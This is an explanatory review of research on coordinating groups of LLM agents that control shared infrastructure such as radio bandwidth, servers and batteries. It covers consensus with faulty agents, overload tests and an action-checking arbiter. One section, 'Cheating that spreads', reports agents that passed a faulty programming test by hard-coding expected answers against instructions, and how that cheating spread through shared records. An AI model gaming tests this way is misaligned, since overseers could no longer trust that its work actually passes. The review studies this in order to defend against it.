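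Across simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more and survived 35.5% longer than groups whose leader was fixed from the start. But results under fixed leaders varied greatly, as the table shows for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful. In the last column, 1 means that all the agents harvested equal amounts.

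| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, concerned for the group | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A good fixed leader did better than an elected one on every measure. The advantage of elections is that they keep a group from being stuck with a bad leader, but an operator that already knows which program leads well can appoint it.

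The comparison with leaderless groups probably also overstates the benefit of elections. The groups with elections included candidates that had been told to care about the group and often took little for themselves. The leaderless groups had no such members, so some of the gain may come from those candidates' restraint rather than from the vote.

The setting resembles a shared bank of batteries, where taking too much now leaves less for later. It is less like a radio cell, because unused bandwidth does not carry over. An operator of real infrastructure can cap what each agent takes, whereas agents in the simulation could ignore the leader's policy. A 50-message discussion might suit planning tomorrow's battery use, but it is far too slow for responding to a fault.

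### Bargaining over bandwidth

In a negotiation, agents don't need to reveal their utilities. Each needs to know only its own requirements and whether it can accept the latest offer. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) simulates a negotiation between two slices of a mobile network. One slice carries ordinary broadband traffic and has to keep its latency below 50 milliseconds. The other carries urgent traffic in bursts, with a limit of 10 milliseconds. They have to divide 60 megahertz of radio bandwidth and 40 gigahertz of computing capacity.

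Each slice's agent has a digital twin, a simulation of its part of the network that predicts the latency an allocation would give. The negotiation runs as follows:

1. Each agent makes an opening offer that says how much bandwidth and computing capacity it wants.
2. The digital twins predict the latency. The agents accept if the offers fit within the total capacity and are good enough for both slices.
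3. Otherwise, an agent whose latency is too high asks for more. If its own latency is acceptable but the offers exceed the capacity or the other slice is in trouble, it gives way. If neither problem exists, it reduces its demand to save energy.
4. After at most five rounds, the agents use the agreed allocation or, failing that, the last one that was feasible.

Chergui and colleagues found that the agents stayed too close to their opening offers, which psychologists call anchoring. They model each agent as maximising its utility minus a penalty for moving away from its first offer. Suppose an agent needs 20 megahertz but opens at 30. If settling at bandwidth a brings a loss of (a − 20)² and a penalty of (a − 30)², the agent settles at 25, and the network powers 5 megahertz that the slice doesn't need.

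To remedy this, they drew the opening offers at random, most often from just below the estimated need. The broadband agent could open anywhere from 60% to 110% of that need, most likely at 90%. The urgent slice had less room for error, so its agent opened at no less than 85%, most likely at 98%. An agent that opens low can still ask for more if its digital twin predicts a breach of the latency limit.

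In 200 trials, the random offers raised energy savings to a peak of 25%, measured against the network's maximum power consumption rather than its consumption under the old offers. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a doubling of the savings. Average latency rose because the agents used more of the delay that their limits allowed, but both slices stayed within those limits.

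The experiment compared only two ways of making an opening offer. In both, the digital twin first calculated the smallest allocation that would meet the latency limit, and the language model received a target based on that figure. A conventional program with the same twin might do as well without negotiating, at least when one company owns both slices. The language model had only 1 billion parameters, and a stronger one might not anchor in the same way.

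The small model took 0.95 seconds on average to respond. Five rounds with two agents would take almost ten seconds if they responded in turn and about five if they responded in parallel. Either is fast enough for rApps but not for xApps, which have to act within a second.

*LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports another failure in the same kind of negotiation. Agents that considered only average latency broke the urgent slice's limit 11 times in 200 trials, because an acceptable average can hide rare, very long delays. Agents that considered the expected latency in the worst 0.001% of cases, and aimed for 8 milliseconds instead of 10, never broke it but saved less energy. Two hundred trials without a breach are still compatible with a true breach rate of about 1.5%, so they cannot confirm 99.999% reliability. The 99.999% figure depends on the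 accuracy of the digital twin.

### Agreement despite faulty agents

Sometimes choosing the same option matters more to the agents than which option they choose. Agreement becomes difficult if the group may contain a Byzantine agent, which may send false or inconsistent messages through fault or malice.

Suppose three controllers must either all open a switch or all leave it closed. If a decision needs all three signatures, one silent controller can block it. If it needs only two, a Byzantine controller can sign "open" with one colleague and "closed" with the other. A group of four controllers can avoid both problems by requiring three signatures. Any two sets of three share at least two members, at most one of whom is Byzantine. The group therefore cannot make two conflicting decisions, because an honest controller would have to sign both, and it will not do so. A silent controller cannot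 block a decision, because the other three can still sign.

The general condition is N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the number of agents and B the number that may be Byzantine, so more than two-thirds of the agents must be honest. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give two further requirements from the classical theory. Exact agreement takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages, and if some agents cannot contact each other directly, the network must stay connected after the removal of any 2B agents. A group of 16 agents, of which five may be Byzantine, needs at least six rounds, or 1,440 messages if every agent writes to every other in each round.

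The condition guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and language models instructed to agree may not behave like one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents random starting numbers between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent sent the others a number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if at least two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

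Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Mentioning that Byzantine agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were timeouts. When Berdoz and colleagues added real Byzantine agents, success became even rarer. The honest agents usually failed to finish and seldom settled on a bad number.

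A very simple program in which each agent adopts the lowest number from the first exchange would have succeeded in every run without faulty agents. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether software can agree, but it is a good reason not to leave agreement to a conversation between small language models.

Anand and Pappas combined the two approaches. They used 15 honest agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, and added Byzantine agents that pushed the numbers up or down. Before each honest agent saw the latest proposals, a classical filter removed the B highest and the B lowest, where B is the maximum number of Byzantine agents. If B is two and the proposals are 1, 20, 22, 24, 25, 26 and 49, the filter leaves 22, 24 and 25. Since at most B proposals are false, the filter removes any that lie outside the honest agents' range.

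With two Byzantine agents and the standard settings, the filter raised agreement from 10% to 100% of ten runs. With four, it raised agreement from 30% to 100%. The filter also worked when there were fewer Byzantine agents than the six it allowed for. With none, it raised agreement from 60% to 100%, probably because the models received a narrower range of numbers.

These results are partly due to the kind of attack. The Byzantine agents pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, but an agent that stayed within the honest range could have got past it. The filter also works only on values that can be sorted from low to high, so it can handle a power setting but not a written plan to restore a damaged grid.

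### Stronger models and written answers

Neither of the number experiments used a leading model. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6-sol in a harder game, though without Byzantine agents. Thirty-six agents had 50 rounds to agree unanimously on red or blue, and each could see only its neighbours' choices. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. If they all agreed in time, each agent earned £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other. Otherwise, they earned nothing.

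Both colours give the group £6.30 in total, and they score equally under the sum, the Nash product and the max-min rule. The agents can use a group utility function to establish that agreement is better than disagreement here, but not to choose between the colours.

ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. Under the same six conditions, six older open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games, and across all the conditions they played, they agreed in 165 of 2,160. ChatGPT's agents were more willing to give up their preferred colour, and they used messages to pass on what they knew about more distant parts of the network.

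The shape of the network still mattered. When the ChatGPT agents formed nine tight groups of four with few links between them, they reached agreement in 18 of 30 games with messages and in none without. An agent that follows its neighbours will stay red inside a red group, even if the next group is blue. Grid controllers that mostly communicate within their own region could get stuck in the same way.

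Written answers can't be sorted like numbers, so the agents need another way to rank them. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had each agent score its neighbours' answers, drop some of those that scored below its own, and revise its answer using the rest. This takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, or 49 calls for seven agents and three rounds.

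One test used 30 common-sense questions and seven agents: four based on GPT-5, two on the weaker GPT-4o and one that was deliberately misleading. When every agent could contact every other, average accuracy under the new method was 69.5% both before and after the exchange. Under an earlier method that relied on each agent's stated confidence, it fell from 69.0% to 14.3%, because the misleading agent always claimed to be completely certain. In this test, the new method protected the group from the misleading agent but did not improve its answers.

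Comparing answers automatically by their meaning is less promising. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found that honest agents' free-text reasons differed so much that a filter loose enough to accept them also accepted most of the carefully disguised false ones. A stricter output format made honest answers about twenty times more alike, so false reasons stood out. Agents that control infrastructure should therefore exchange structured proposals, with fixed fields for the setting, the evidence and the expected effect.

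Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their own protocol. Eight honest agents split five to three over a claim, and two Byzantine agents then joined the minority to make it a tie. The published tie-break rule selected the minority's answer, so the protocol certified that answer with enough valid signatures. They fixed the flaw by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of cases that ended in a decision by at most two percentage points.

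## Testing a group of agents before it gets control

Agents that work well alone can overload a shared battery or leave a server idle when they act together. An operator can look for such failures by letting the whole group control a simulated resource with limited capacity before it controls the real one.

### The El Farol test and its random baseline

The best-known test of this kind adapts the El Farol bar problem. In each round, every agent decides whether to request one unit of a resource that can supply only C units. If C or fewer agents request a unit, they all get one, but if more do, the system overloads. The agents choose at the same time and usually see only the number of requests in recent rounds. A forecast that all the agents share will be wrong, because if they all expect low demand, they all request a unit. In the economist W. Brian Arthur's original version, people use simple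 rules to forecast attendance at a bar. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), attendance hovered near the bar's capacity but fluctuated considerably.

With four agents and a capacity of two, a natural baseline is for each agent to toss a fair coin every round. The coins can fall in 16 equally likely ways.

| Requests | Ways | Result |
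|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Two units idle |
| 1 | 4 | One unit idle |
| 2 | 6 | Full use |
| 3 | 4 | Overload |
| 4 | 1 | Overload |

Three or four agents make requests in 5 of the 16 cases, so independent coin tosses overload the system 31.25% of the time. Agents that each request with probability 1/4 overload it only 5.1% of the time, but together they ask for an average of one unit a round, so at least half the capacity goes unused on average. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the group utility function weighs overloads against idle capacity. A rota that lets two agents request at a time is better than both methods because it causes no overloads and leaves no capacity idle, so coin tosses are a weak baseline.

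### Larger models and overload

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports 43 runs of this test with groups of three or four agents. With four agents and a capacity of two, smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson's explanation is that models with similar habits of reasoning draw the same conclusion from the same recent history, and so act together.

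Correlation between agents cannot be the whole explanation, because it makes their requests bunch together without raising the average number. Every overload takes at least three requests, so the larger models must have averaged at least 3 × 0.725 = 2.175 requests a round, which is more than the capacity.

The scoring encouraged agents to request too often. An agent scored +1 for requesting when there was no overload, +1 for holding back when there was one, and −1 otherwise. Suppose three agents toss coins. The fourth scores +1 half the time if it requests, but only one time in eight if it holds back, because all three others must then request. It should therefore request every time. If all four agents choose independently and settle where requesting and holding back have the same expected score, each requests about 65% of the time and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller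 models came close to that figure. Mori and Johnson compared the agents, which pursued their own scores, with a coin-toss baseline in which every agent requests half the time, the rate that gives the highest expected sum of the four scores.

Two of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Mori and Johnson define an agent's overload contribution as the share of all rounds in which it sends a request and the system overloads. At least three of the four agents contribute to every overload, so an overload rate of 72.5% implies an average contribution of at least 54.4%. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with larger models in a cluster of 42 agents that averages 20.6%. The contributions of all 42 agents add up to about 8.7, but those of the 19 alone should add up to at least 9.9. Either the two results come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

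The comparison of model sizes is weak for other reasons too. As Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs varied the group size, capacity, models, prompts and method of adding randomness all at once. The prompts alone had a large effect. In groups of three larger models with a capacity of one, the overload rate was 25% when the prompt described every agent as cautious, 70% for contrarians, 81% for trend-followers and 89% for optimists. That range is more than three times the gap between smaller and larger models. The models are also much less capable than those an operator could deploy now.

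The agents could not communicate, but communication may not be enough. The 20 agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) could talk to one another, but Mori and Johnson report that attendance still fluctuated slightly above capacity.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, looked at how the results depend on capacity. Seven agents competed for between one and six units, at five levels of sophistication:

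1. Identical agents request at random with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents.
2. Identical models learn how closely to follow their own forecasts.
3. Different models follow their own forecasts without learning.
4. Different models learn how closely to follow their forecasts.
5. Different models learn and also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes.

When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, level 1 overloaded the system least and level 2 most. When capacity was clearly more than half, levels 4 and 5 hardly ever overloaded it. The crossover near half also appeared with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson attributes it to the size of the tribes. Seven agents typically split into two tribes of three and a single agent. A tribe of three that acts together exceeds a capacity of two but fits within a capacity of four.

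Johnson's agents were much simpler than today's LLM agents. They used models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2 from 2019. Each model took recent request counts as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. Code then converted the prediction into a probability and used it to choose the action at random. Code also created the tribes by moving agents between groups according to a loyalty score. The experiment therefore shows how tribes would affect demand, but it doesn't show that LLM agents form tribes.

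The scoring also needs care here. At a capacity of one, the most successful level-5 agents "won" 84.2% of rounds, even though the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. An agent wins an overloaded round by holding back, so most of those wins brought it nothing. When capacity was plentiful, average demand at level 5 stayed at three or four units, so overloads were rare partly because capacity went unused.

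### Correct information and an idle server

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested five much newer models in a setting closer to a cloud service. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. In each of four rounds, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B, or wait. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered and could process six jobs a round. If a server received too many jobs, a lottery decided which ones it processed.

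All the agents read the same status report, which was two rounds out of date and therefore listed server A as unavailable until the end. A well-coordinated group could still have finished all 16 jobs.

The agents first had to discover that A was working again. In one version of the test, GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of its deadlines. A 69-word note that A might recover once and would then stay up cut this to 6.8%. A reminder of similar length about rules the agents already had cut it only to 51.6%.

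The note's effect depended on the layout of the report. Ezaki and colleagues tested a case where no agent had yet tried A. Without the note, no agent chose A in any of 1,152 decisions. With the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in 1.4% of decisions when the report was compact, and in 99.3% when it was longer and gave each server its own observation time.

A separate test looked at what agents do once a shared record shows that A has just processed a job. Nine jobs remained with one round to go. The group could finish eight of them, for example by sending seven to A and two to B, but only six if all nine went to A. If each agent independently picks A with the same probability, the group finishes at most 7.40 jobs on average, which happens when that probability is about 0.74.

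None of the five models reached 7.40 jobs. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and finished between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and finished 4.88. Without the record, Sol finished only 2.12 jobs. For the other models, the record changed the result by anything from a gain of 0.25 jobs to a loss of 1.00.

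Selfishness explains very little of the shortfall. The prompts told each agent to look after its own job, but a selfish agent that expected the other eight to choose A would choose B, where it was certain to finish, because its chance of finishing at A was only 6/9. If all the agents knew the situation and pursued their own jobs perfectly, each would choose A with probability 0.81 and the group would finish an average of 7.29 jobs. Private goals would therefore account for 0.11 jobs of the shortfall, and unanimity accounted for another 1.29. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine jobs remained did not fix this.

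The agents had received identical prompts, so none had a reason to act differently from the rest. Ezaki and colleagues therefore added a random number to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
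|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent 160 of 216 jobs to A when the numbers were the same and 158 when they differed, so the improvement came from how the choices were spread within each group. A shared number made Sol's results worse because seven of the 24 groups responded by sending most of their jobs to the small server.

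Haiku needed an explicit rule. When the prompt told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule, which left agents with higher numbers free to choose, lowered Luna's result from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of those agents went to B too. A simple scheduler that knew the capacities could finish eight jobs every time. Ezaki and colleagues suggest comparing such a scheduler with an AI coordinator.

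A group that unanimously sent everything to A lost nothing if only six jobs were left or if it had one more round before the deadline. The experiment covered only two servers and one recovery, and the agents could not send messages. But many real services also give each client the same status page and let it choose for itself.

### Giving every agent the same goal

An earlier experiment suggests that a common goal would not have solved the problem. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent in a group of four decided once whether to take part in a task. Their goal, given in the prompt, was to minimise the group's expected loss, (f − q)², where f is the share of agents that take part and q was 1/3. This is equivalent to giving every agent the same group utility function to maximise.

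The loss is lowest, at 0.007, when one of the four agents takes part. It is 0.111 when none do and 0.444 when all do. If each agent independently takes part with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056.

| What the prompt included | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A different random identifier or number for each agent | 0.04–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |
| One random identifier for the whole group | 0.21 | 0.19 |
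| Different identifiers created at the same moment | 0.385 | 0.368 |

The models tended to treat an identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the range. When four agents shared an identifier, about nine in ten groups were unanimous. Almost every agent also took part when the identifiers were different but created at the same moment. Such identifiers begin with the same digits, which encode the time and currently put the number near the bottom of the range. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the harm from a shared identifier but did not remove it.

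The agents did not know how many of them there were and had no assigned roles, so they could not have worked out that exactly one should take part. A designer who told them their number and assigned roles might get much better results. But the test shows that agents can share a clear group utility function and still fail because they all act on it in the same way. Difference rewards have the same limitation, because they can give identical agents identical reasons to move.

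In other settings private goals do much more damage. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five service agents shared a server with 20 units of computing capacity. Each agent requested between two and eight units a round. If the total exceeded 20, the server throttled the agents by multiplying every request by (20/total)². If all five agents ask for four units, each gets four. If one then raises its request to eight, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for eight, each gets only two.

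Huang and colleagues varied the order of two goals in the prompt: doing one's own task well and avoiding throttling. The group used the server more efficiently when avoiding throttling came first, or when the prompt gave no order, than when the agent's own task came first. Throttling still occurred in all three conditions, partly because some agents would not cut their requests. The prompts ranked the goals but did not specify how much task quality was worth a given amount of throttling, so this was only a partial test of a group objective. Each condition ran for just five rounds. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that LLM agents tended to cooperate in a network allocation game when they had the opportunity, though the results depended on the prompt and model.

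Most of these experiments gave agents only private goals. Mori and Johnson told each agent to maximise its own score, Johnson rewarded agents individually, and the agents in the two-server test looked after their own jobs. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) still rewards each agent for its own result, even where its prompt includes the best attendance for the group. Such tests show how self-interested agents behave together, but not how well the same agents would do if each maximised a group utility function.

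### Similar models and shared messages

Copies of one model are good at giving the same answer as one another but bad at giving different ones. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and a group of people to name things such as a city or a letter. When trying to match a partner's answer, copies of the same model succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When trying to give a different answer, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with only 3.5% for people. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found the same pattern in a range of games. Similarity therefore helps agents in consensus tests but hurts them when they have to divide up a resource.

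Using different models makes agents less likely to make the same choice, but perhaps not by as much as an operator would hope. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, different models made the same choice less often than copies of the same model did. But when Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models the same identifiers, the models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with the 53% expected by chance. Giving agents titles doesn't necessarily help them choose differently. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents that had to pick different targets kept choosing the same one even after the designers labelled one agent Leader and the other Follower, because the labels did not say which target each agent should pick.

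A message that warns agents about crowding can make it worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of drivers who used it, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the less crowded road, the average trip took 64 minutes. Adding a sentence that warned that many other drivers might switch to that road raised the average to 95. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected everyone else to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

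Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all of them. In groups of 20 agents that otherwise received the previous day's travel times, warning five lowered the average trip from 71 to 65 minutes, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. Groups of only people still split almost evenly between the roads when they were warned. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80, a difference that the average for the whole group would not have shown.

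The format of a message can affect what agents do as much as its content does. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading where the others were. Groups of GPT agents always synchronized when they read numerical summaries and never did when they read histograms. Claude showed the opposite pattern in one of the settings.

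### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy each other's rule-breaking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents solved programming problems. One of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass it only by writing code that produced the expected answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

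When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents that the test was faulty reduced the share of agents cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. In a separate test with small teams, one cheating agent led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two.

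The effect depended heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't be used to estimate how often cheating would start in a real network. An operator still has reason to check what happens when one agent exceeds its quota and the shared log marks the action as successful, because testing each agent alone would miss it.

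### A test procedure

A useful test starts with a written group utility function, so that the operator cannot choose a measure afterwards that makes the agents look good. For the two servers, the function could be the number of jobs finished by the deadline. For a battery, it would need to penalize both overloads and idle capacity.

The operator can then proceed as follows:

1. **Calculate the baselines.** These should include independent random choice at the best common probability, a simple scheduler that reads the same reports as the agents, and the best result attainable with full information. If the scheduler does better than the agents, it should have the job.
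2. **Run the whole group in a simulator.** The agents should use the prompts, reports, delays and identifiers that they will have in service.
3. **Change one thing at a time.** Useful variations include the number of agents, the capacity, the mix of models, the format and age of the reports, and whether agents can send messages. One run should include an agent that breaks the rules.
4. **Compare goals.** The same agents should run with private goals, with the group utility function and with difference rewards, first with identical inputs and then with different numbers or roles. If only the change of goal helps, the private goals were at fault. If only the change of inputs helps, the agents were too much alike.

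A single score cannot reveal what went wrong, so the operator should record several measures.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Average demand compared with capacity | Agents ask for too much or too little |
| How often agents make the same choice, compared with chance | Agents act alike |
| Frequency and size of overloads | Rare but severe failures |
| Capacity left idle while jobs wait | Agents crowd onto one resource |
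| Longest wait and average cost for each agent or user | A good average hides someone who does badly |
| Violations after one agent breaks a rule | Cheating spreads |

The longest wait matters because a cautious agent can fail without causing an overload. In Mori and Johnson's experiments, the longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds in the most cautious cluster. Testers also need to define "compared with chance" before the test begins. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any finding of excessive agreement depends on what one assumes independent choices would look like. For example, agents that each choose server A 90% of the time will often agree even if they choose independently.

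As in the bandwidth negotiations, a clean record does not rule out overloads. After 300 independent runs without one, the true rate could still be about 1%. Agents in the same group influence one another or share inputs, so the operator should count each group run as one observation, rather than counting individual decisions. Runs on different days also help. In the two-server test, Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the same task without the success record on several occasions, and the share of jobs it sent to A ranged from 27% to 52%. A model's provider can also change the model without changing its name, so the operator should repeat a short version of the test at regular intervals and after every known update.

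## Checking actions before they reach the infrastructure

Agents from different owners may never agree on a full group utility function, and no test covers every situation they will meet. An operator can instead let the agents pursue their own goals but send every action through an arbiter that enforces a few shared conditions. The arbiter only needs a record of how much capacity exists, which services must keep a minimum, and when each setting last changed. It doesn't need a formula for how much delay is acceptable to save a watt.

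AURA, the arbiter in *Taming the Agentic RAN* (September 2026), is one of the simplest designs of this kind.

### How old measurements cause overshoot

The cell in the study has 51 resource blocks, the units in which a 5G cell allocates its spectrum. The agents share three settings: the quota for slice 1, which carries urgent traffic; the quota for slice 2, which carries bulk data; and a cap on the total, which serves as a proxy for energy use. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the network reduces both proportionally.

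The latency agent adds two blocks to slice 1's quota whenever the measured delay exceeds 18 milliseconds. It does the same for slice 2 when throughput falls below 8 megabits per second, and lowers the quotas again when both targets are met with a comfortable margin. The energy agent cuts the cap by two blocks when traffic uses less than 72% of it, and raises it by two when traffic uses more than 92%. Neither agent has information about the other. When the latency agent creates spare capacity, the energy agent removes it as waste.

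Each agent acts every five seconds, but an action takes about seven seconds to show up fully in the measurements, so an agent takes its second step before it has seen the full result of the first. Suppose traffic uses 30 blocks and the cap starts at 48. With current figures, the energy agent would stop cutting at 40, where utilisation is 75%. But its figures are seven seconds old and still show a cap of 42 and a utilisation of 71%, so it cuts again, to 38. When traffic grows, the agent raises the cap too far for the same reason.

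According to the study, the settings will swing back and forth permanently if the agents react to each other so strongly that a small change comes back larger. The swing is then at least the step size times the number of action periods in the delay, rounded up, which is 2 × 2 = 4 blocks here. The proof is only a sketch, and it shows only that the settings cannot stay near the point where neither agent would change its setting. They could also run to an extreme and stay there, since a larger quota leads to a smaller cap, which leads to a still larger quota.

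Control theory offers a more general reason to slow agents down. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse a system whose controller switches between modes. Each switch can magnify a disturbance, which then dies away, and delay makes it die away more slowly. The system is stable if

average time between switches > ln ν / (γ − βτ),

where ν is the largest factor by which a switch magnifies the disturbance, γ is the rate of decay without delay, τ is the total delay and β is the system's sensitivity to delay. In their simulated example, the minimum time without delay is 1.3 seconds. If delay halved the rate of decay, the minimum would double to 2.6 seconds. If delay cancelled the decay altogether, no waiting time would satisfy the condition.

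Some systems that violate the condition are still stable, and the analysis covers only one agent. But Eslami and Yu point out that when different agents control the delays and the switching, no agent can check the condition alone. The agents would need to share a budget or accept a supervisor.

### Three checks and a priority order

Under AURA, an agent submits a proposal that states its effect on the shared settings. The arbiter admits the proposal if it passes three checks:

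1. **Feasibility.** The quotas must fit within the cap, the cap must fit within the 51 blocks, and slice 1 must keep a minimum quota.
2. **Waiting time.** No setting that the proposal affects may have changed in the past eight seconds.
3. **Minimum size.** The change must be at least one block.

If proposals conflict, those that restore a service target come first, then those that raise throughput, then those that save energy. When the arbiter rejects a proposal, it returns the failed condition to the agent, which can try again after taking new measurements. Because eight seconds is longer than the feedback delay, every change to a setting is based on measurements that reflect the previous change.

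The next table traces both arrangements from the study's starting point, with quotas of 22 and 18 and a cap of 48. It assumes that the measured delay stays above its target and utilisation stays below 72%, so both agents keep trying to change the quotas.

| Seconds | No arbiter: slice 1 quota, cap | Blocks that slices 1 and 2 can use | With AURA: slice 1 quota, cap | Arbiter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
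| 0 | 22, 48 | 22 and 18 | 22, 48 | |
| 5 | 24, 46 | 24 and 18 | 24, 46 | Admits both |
| 10 | 26, 44 | 26 and 18 | 24, 46 | Rejects both: too soon |
| 15 | 28, 42 | 25.6 and 16.4 | 26, 44 | Admits both |
| 20 | 30, 40 | 25.0 and 15.0 | 26, 44 | Rejects both: too soon |
| 25 | 32, 38 | 24.3 and 13.7 | 26, 44 | Rejects both: not feasible |

Without the arbiter, slice 1's quota grows by ten blocks, but the slice can use fewer blocks after 25 seconds than after 10 seconds. Slice 2 loses more than four blocks, although no agent has changed its quota. With the arbiter, the settings stop at quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44, roughly where they settled in the study. The quotas then add up to the cap, so the arbiter rejects any larger quota or smaller cap until an agent lowers a quota or raises the cap.

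The waiting time delays useful changes too. Agents that act every five seconds can change a setting only every ten, so five steps in the same direction take 40 seconds instead of 20.

### What AURA achieved

The researchers ran real 5G software over a simulated radio link. They tested each arrangement in five six-minute runs, and traffic rose and fell twice in each run. The swings in the table leave out the first 40 seconds.

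| Arrangement | Swing of slice 1 quota (blocks) | Swing of cap (blocks) | Slice 2 misses its throughput target | Slice 1 misses its delay target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 82.8% |
| Latency agent only | 19.0 | 0 | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 10.4 | 8.4 | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3% | 92.9% |

AURA cut the cap's swing from 8.4 blocks to 0.4. It also nearly ended the starvation of slice 2, which had missed its target 40% to 55% of the time when agents acted without an arbiter.

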